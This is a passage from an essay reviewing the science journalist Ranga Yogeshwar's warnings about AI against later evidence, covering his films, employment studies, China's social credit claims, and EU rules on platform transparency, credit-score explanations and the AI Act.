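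If the time of day someone submits an application can count against them, keeping obviously private matters private is no longer enough. Yogeshwar devotes a whole part of the book to privacy, titled "An Outdated Concept?". One chapter, "My Digital Betrayal", describes an experiment in which he put himself under surveillance.

### Two films

Yogeshwar took these concerns to television in *Der große Umbruch* ("The Great Upheaval"), a 45-minute film made with the science journalist Tilman Wolff. It is also available with English subtitles as Autentic's *Generation Algorithm* (2019). Deutsche Welle titled it *The great leap forward* (2019). In the film, Yogeshwar visits AI research centres in Europe, the United States and China. It covers algorithms that detect cancer and Parkinson's disease, then turns to loans, insurance, employee assessment and surveillance.

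For the sequel, titled *The Big Reset 2.0* in English, the two again travelled widely to speak to leading experts. DW describes it as a film about fake news, robots and autonomous weapons, and about where society should set limits. Weapons are the hardest case for anyone who worries about unexplained decisions, because a wrong decision can kill someone, while a borrower whom a program wrongly refuses can still try another bank.

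Both films warn that AI can forge sound and video so well that people will find it increasingly hard to tell truth from fiction. The warning has held up well, and Yogeshwar was early to the subject, since his 2017 book already had chapters on the future of images, voices and information. But to mislead people, a forgery also has to reach an audience that believes it. In October 2026 the news site The Record reported on Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that had used ChatGPT (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators faked leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranians' AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

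### Can people follow how an AI system decides?

According to DW's summary of the first film, humans "can no longer comprehend" how algorithms reach their decisions. "No longer" is misleading, because nobody could ever read a large neural network the way one reads written rules. Researchers have since learned to read parts of one. They run many texts through the network, find the passages that activate a particular neuron, and look for what those passages have in common. They then change the neuron's activity to see how the output changes. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function.

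A complete explanation is still far off. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inside of the company's models, has moved away from trying to explain them fully. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The film's claim is therefore too absolute but still broadly right.

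Interpretability research does little for someone whose bank has just turned them down. Learning that a certain neuron responds to night-time applications does not give them a good reason for the refusal. Many credit scores also come from fairly simple formulas that the company's staff can read but applicants cannot, because the company keeps them secret, and this research will not change that.

### Have many jobs gone?

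In its text on the first film, DW predicts that AI will make "many professions superfluous", but in its text on the sequel it expects this of "some jobs". The milder prediction fits the evidence better so far. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they titled their August 2026 paper *No Widespread Displacement*. French companies have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but in October 2026 the Banque de France found no discernible fall in total headcount. The Institute for Employment Research projected in 2025 that AI would hardly change the total number of jobs in Germany over fifteen years, because new jobs would replace those that disappeared.

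Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak economy may explain part of the gap in other countries too. However, employers need time to reorganise work, and the studies mostly cover years when the models were much weaker than they are now. The studies are evidence against mass unemployment by 2026, but Yogeshwar and Wolff's film did not predict it by that date.

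### Rongcheng

The claim about China has held up worst. DW's summary of the first film states that the coastal city of Rongcheng uses an "AI-supported" social credit system to monitor and assess its citizens. The journalist Simina Mistreanu had visited Rongcheng a year earlier for *Foreign Policy* and described a much more old-fashioned system in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (2018). Residents started with 1,000 points. They lost five for a traffic ticket and gained thirty for a city-level award, such as one for a heroic act. Officials applied a written list of rewards and deductions, which is an algorithm only in the broad sense of a set of rules.

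Vincent Brussee, a researcher at the Berlin institute MERICS, wrote in *Foreign Policy* in 2021 that social credit in China was fragmented, local and mostly aimed at businesses. The Chinese leadership issued new guidelines in March 2025 that did not introduce a national score for citizens either. The Digital-Manifest contained a similar mistake about the "Citizen Score" four years before the film.

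A points list can still do harm. In 2022, Zeyi Yang reported in *MIT Technology Review* that one Rongcheng resident had lost 950 points within three weeks for repeatedly circulating letters about a medical dispute. The punishment was no fairer because people could see which rule the officials had applied. Xinjiang would have given the film-makers a better example of surveillance that does depend on combining masses of data. In May 2019, a few months before DW showed the film, Human Rights Watch published its findings from reverse-engineering a police app used there. The app was part of a system that flagged people for investigation for things like using too much electricity or avoiding the front door.

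## What does he want democracies to do, and how far has the law gone that way?

Yogeshwar is more specific about what worries him than about what parliaments should do. He has made his proposals in many interviews and talks, and gave the fullest set to Dohnke in April 2018, half a year after the book came out. Some of what he asked for is now European law, although nothing suggests that lawmakers got the ideas from him.

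### The proposals of 2018

When Dohnke asked whether people were losing too much digital power through ignorance, Yogeshwar said the risk was real. He compared people to children who unwrap a present and start playing at once, and said society lacked "a kind of user manual for progress". He said Google and Facebook had become "systemically relevant", a term Germans knew from the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued banks too important to fail. A network with so much influence on how people deal with one another should therefore disclose its algorithms, he argued. He did not say to whom, or whether he meant the program code, the data or a plain-language description.

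He also explained that by "reflected progress" he means that a society should think seriously about its goals before considering which technologies might help to reach them. His main example was car traffic. An engineer who starts with the car will make it safer and more efficient, as the industry has done for decades. Someone who starts with the goal of moving people around a city may conclude that the city needs fewer cars, since by Yogeshwar's figures one shared car replaces about twenty private ones and frees some 200 square metres of street.

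The order is less strict in practice than in his definition. He told Dohnke that people sometimes wish for a different future without seeing how to get there, and that inventions can then show them a way. He hoped, for instance, that robots would be weeding fields within ten years, so that farmers could give up herbicides. Many people already wanted less poison on the fields, but the goal became realistic only once such machines seemed possible. People often learn what they can reasonably want by seeing what has become possible, so a society cannot settle its goals once and then choose technology to meet them.

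Yogeshwar thought that laws could help "to some extent". His example was the catalytic converter, which he said California had introduced by law in 1968, and which he said had improved individual cars but not traffic. The date is too early, because most new American cars got converters only with the 1975 models. But the actual history supports his argument better than his version does. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90 per cent within a few years, although they protested that they did not know how. They won some delays and then fitted converters. The law is an example of reflected progress, because Congress set the goal and left the technology to the engineers.

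Last, he said that if machines take over much of the work, a society that turns a minority into winners and everyone else into losers will not be stable. He mentioned an unconditional basic income as a first approach and agreed with Dohnke that many people reject it because they define themselves through their work. BBVA (2019), a Spanish bank, released a talk of his as a podcast the following February, and its title, *Artificial intelligence will reveal our true value as humans*, touches on the same question of self-respect. Germany's foreign broadcaster has also published three undated video interviews with him, including DW Akademie's *AI applications in journalism* and one titled "Legislation as key tool of democracy". The latter title sounds more confident about laws than he was with Dohnke.

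### From "Try it!" to "Stop"

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made him more worried about control, though at first also more enthusiastic. In NIM Insights' *We Will Start to Organize our Everyday Lives More Effectively Using AI* (2024), he said he had raised neural networks at a ministry meeting in the early 1990s. He said his real wake-up call was the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design behind today's language models. He also said a machine had written the paper's abstract, which is wrong because the model in the paper translated sentences and could not have written an abstract.

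He advised readers to use AI with open eyes and without fear. He said that many people who dismiss it have no idea about it, and that he always says, "Try it!" For example, one can photograph a faulty heating pump and ask an AI system what is wrong. The owner of the broken coffee machine in his book could also ask AI for help, but would still be unable to open the casing.

He now went further on the dangers than he had in 2018. He said AI is the first technology that can reinforce itself, because today's AI can influence the development of tomorrow's. Later evidence supports this claim. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had until October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping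 with the research. Yogeshwar also described an extreme scenario in which AI treats people roughly as people treat farm animals. He wanted a more intensive debate about "guardrails", praised the EU's AI Act as a first step, and insisted that humans must keep the power to switch AI off, even though he found the idea of staying in control almost illusory.

In the same interview, he explained "reflected progress" as being open to new things and using one's brain, which individuals can do without a vote. This was narrower than his 2018 version, in which a whole society had to agree on where it wanted to go.

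By October 2026 he had grown more critical of what AI does to its users. On a live podcast in Düsseldorf, he said that AI was "stealing the processes" from people who write or make music, and that society must say "stop" in some places (Lebedjew, 2026, *Wie verändert Innovation unsere Gesellschaft, Ranga Yogeshwar?*). In 2018 he had hoped that machines would take over work and leave people more time for education and culture, but now the machines were writing and composing too. He can reasonably call this theft even if nobody takes anything away, because people who no longer struggle with a text lose the practice that made them able to judge one.

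He has also changed his mind about doing without things. He told Dohnke that anyone who presents sustainability as a sacrifice will fail, and that activists who asked people to consume less had not understood this. But in Düsseldorf he asked, "What really helps us, and what can we do without?" and argued that replacing fossil technologies with electric ones does not solve the basic problem if nobody questions their own consumption. This message is uncomfortable for a speaker who prefers to encourage his audience, but it makes his programme more honest, because a society that chooses goals first has to be able to turn down a technology that works.

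The podcast was headlined with his remark that culture is "the actual task, the key", and he has taken the subject into the theatre. In 2025 he gave one of the opening speeches at a festival in Stuttgart, according to MSC BW's *Innovationslabor Zukunft/ Innovation Lab Future*. AMCRS's *Innovationslabor Zukunft at Schauspiel Stuttgart* (2025) announced thirty events over five days on a stage of the city's main theatre, on questions such as whether an AI can direct a play and who is programming whom. He returned in December 2026 to help open that year's "KI-Labor" there, according to Reichardt's *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen utopischem Hype und dystopischer Katastrophe* (2026). Such evenings may well change how an audience thinks about AI, but a platform can ignore them, so his older demand for disclosure still matters.

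### What platforms have to disclose

Germany's federal states have written something similar into law. Since November 2020, their Interstate Media Treaty has required search engines and social networks to publish the main criteria by which they select and rank content, and to explain in understandable language how their algorithms work.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest services since August 2023, goes much further. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have extra duties because of their size alone, which is close to Yogeshwar's idea of systemic relevance. Their terms and conditions must state the main factors that determine what users see, and they must let users switch to a feed that does not rely on a profile of them. Every year they must assess the risks their services create,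 such as risks to elections or the health of minors, and pay independent auditors to check their compliance. The European Commission can order them to explain their algorithms and give officials access to them.

Researchers can also apply for internal data, under rules in force since October 2025. A researcher in Germany applies to the Federal Network Agency or directly to the authority in the country where the platform has its European headquarters, which is often Ireland. That authority checks that the researcher is independent, can protect the data and needs it to study a risk to society, and then orders the platform to hand it over. The platform has fifteen days to object that this would endanger its security or its trade secrets.

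The DSA does not require companies to publish their code. The public gets a description, while researchers and officials can see more. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the law, €120 million, on Elon Musk's network X. The breaches did not concern the ranking algorithm; X had misled users with its blue check marks, kept an inadequate archive of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

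### What published code explains

X is also the best test of full disclosure, because it came close to it in spring 2023, when the company, then still called Twitter, published much of the code for its main feed. A neural network estimated how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways. The program multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results, and posts with higher totals appeared higher in the feed. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report to the moderators minus 369.

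Suppose the network predicts that 20 per cent of readers will like a holiday photo and 1 per cent will reply. The photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01, or about 0.24. An insulting remark about a politician, which 5 per cent are predicted to like and 6 per cent to answer, scores about 0.84. If the network also predicts that one reader in 500 will report the remark, its score falls to about 0.10, below the photo's. If it predicts only one report per 1,000 readers, the remark scores about 0.47 and still ranks above the photo. The formula is public, but nobody can tell which post would rank higher without the network's estimates, and Twitter published neither the trained network nor its training data.

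This is the main technical objection to Yogeshwar's proposal, and it applies to any system as opaque as the neural networks that Drechsler described to Wenke. Yogeshwar knew of the problem in 2018. In the interview in which he asked for disclosure, he also said that even experts did not understand how neural networks really work, but he did not connect the two remarks.

The code did show, though, that the company valued one reply as much as 27 likes, and therefore rewarded posts that start arguments. People set that number, so others can dispute it, and a parliament could ask about it without knowing anything about neural networks. Disclosure is most useful for such choices, and becomes less useful as companies leave more to the network. In the version that X published in January 2026, the engineers had removed nearly all the hand-written features.

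Outsiders can also measure a system's effects without seeing its code. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and three colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed shifted towards more conservative positions on some political questions, an effect nobody could have found by reading the code. A democracy that wants to know how a platform affects public opinion therefore gets more from the DSA's access for researchers than from Yogeshwar's proposal taken literally.

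Companies also object that disclosure helps people cheat, which is partly true. Anyone who read Twitter's weights knew that provoking replies would boost a post, and a spammer who knows what a filter looks for can write messages that evade it. That is a good reason to show some details only to officials and researchers, as the DSA does. But professional marketers find out much of this by trial and error anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps the information from ordinary users. Some adaptation is also what the company wants, as when a borrower learns that late payments lower a credit score and starts paying on time.

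### The right to an explanation

Credit scoring is where the law has come closest to what a citizen might expect from Yogeshwar's "user manual". After a loan applicant was rejected, the German credit agency Schufa told them their score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. Schufa argued that it only supplies a number and the bank makes the decision. But the bank could not explain the score, which left the applicant without a full explanation from either.

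On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The EU's data protection regulation allows such decisions only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent, and entitles the person affected to meaningful information about the logic behind them. A lender can still try to avoid these rules by arguing that the score was only one factor among several, which is hard for a customer to disprove.

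In February 2025 the same court specified what the information has to contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The judges ruled that the agency must tell the customer, briefly and clearly, which personal data it used and how. A complicated formula does not meet this requirement, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result could. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it has to show the material to an authority or a court, which then weighs that claim against the customer's right to the information.

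The ruling improves on the demand to disclose algorithms because it focuses on what the refused customer needs to know. If a bank rejected a nurse for applying at three in the morning, she could learn that the same application would have succeeded at noon. She could then object to the bank's rule, and a journalist could write about it, though the rule itself would be no fairer.

In 2026 Schufa itself introduced a simpler score that consumers can calculate from twelve criteria, including missed payments, the age of their oldest bank account and how long they have lived at their address. This openness has limits, because people who have to move for work still lose points even though everyone can now see that moving house lowers the score.

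### Keeping a hand on the plug

The EU's AI Act contains a fairly exact version of what Yogeshwar asked for in 2024. It classes systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, among others, as "high-risk". People must be able to oversee these systems, override their results and halt them with a "stop button or a similar procedure". The makers must also supply instructions for use that describe each system's accuracy and known risks, but these go to the bank or employer, not to the person being assessed.

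None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It did so because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. The delay is reasonable, but it also illustrates Yogeshwar's complaint in 2017 that technology moves faster than public decisions, since Europeans will have had ChatGPT for five years before the central part of their AI law applies.

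Some parts of the Act are in force. Since February 2025 it has prohibited certain kinds of social scoring and manipulation that cause serious harm, and these bans are the closest the law comes to his "stop in some places". Since August 2025 developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of human control, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. No ban covers his examples of writing and music, and it is hard to imagine a sensible one. If people are to keep writing for themselves, schools and parents will have to make sure they do.

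The AI Act takes the systems that companies want to sell, sorts them by risk and attaches conditions. As a whole, it does not follow the order of reflected progress, because lawmakers did not first ask what Europeans would like AI to achieve. Asking that would have been slow and contentious, and companies would have kept selling their systems in the meantime.

The Act also exempts military systems, so it does not cover the machines for which an off switch matters most. International rules would have to cover these. Yogeshwar told Dohnke that no single country can shape a common future and that a global economy needs "a certain synchronicity of insight". Countries have been slow to reach even modest agreement on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules, as *The Science Diplomat*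 reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

### Ownership

A platform can meet every transparency duty and still belong to one man. Verfassungsblog's *It's the Oligarchy, Stupid!* (2026) grants that data protection, discrimination and the technical quality of algorithms are important, but argues that a debate about them falls short, because algorithmic power now serves a new tech oligarchy's anti-democratic project of world domination. The philosopher Zimmermann (2026) made a calmer version of the argument at re:publica in May, in *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*. She argued that widespread access to AI does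 not mean that ordinary people control how companies build and use it.

Her argument weakens Yogeshwar's advice to try AI out, since a billion people can become skilled users of a product without gaining any say over it. It also applies to disclosure, since publishing the weight of a reply did not give Twitter's users the power to change it. Enforcement also depends on political strength. Less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner and leading figure behind the DSA, and the two heads of the German organisation HateAid from entering the country.

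The best argument for transparency is that people cannot contest power they cannot see. The Commission could fine X for obstructing researchers only because a law gave researchers a right to the data. But transparency also needs other laws to support it, and Yogeshwar has said little about these. In 2024 he told NIM Insights that the time of the monopolists was ending, mentioned the American debate about breaking up Google, and hoped that neutral providers of AI might enter the market. He also admitted that only the tech giants could afford to train large models. That admission has held up better than his forecast about monopolists, as an American judge refused in September 2025 to make Google sell its browser Chrome, although he ordered it to share some search data with competitors.

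The EU has tried to limit the power of the largest companies without changing who owns them. Since March 2024, its Digital Markets Act has required "gatekeepers" to open parts of their services to rivals, and Meta has to let other messengers connect to WhatsApp. The first two to connect, in November 2025, were the little-known services BirdyChat and Haiket.

Zimmermann wants communities to find new ways to shape AI together, beyond voting and endless debate. Belgium tried one in 2024, when sixty randomly chosen citizens spent three weekends working out what they expected of AI in Europe. This is probably the closest any government has come to choosing goals before technology, but it still fell far short because the panel could only make recommendations.

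Governments have done least about Yogeshwar's society of few winners. Neither Germany nor the EU has a basic income or a law that shares out the gains from AI. In a German trial that ended in 2024, 107 people received €1,200 a month for three years, and on average they kept working about forty hours a week, much like a comparison group. This counters the fear that people would stop working, at least when they know the payments will end, but it is little evidence of what would happen in a country where machines have taken the jobs. In October 2025, more than 60 per cent of voters in a Hamburg referendum rejected a further trial.
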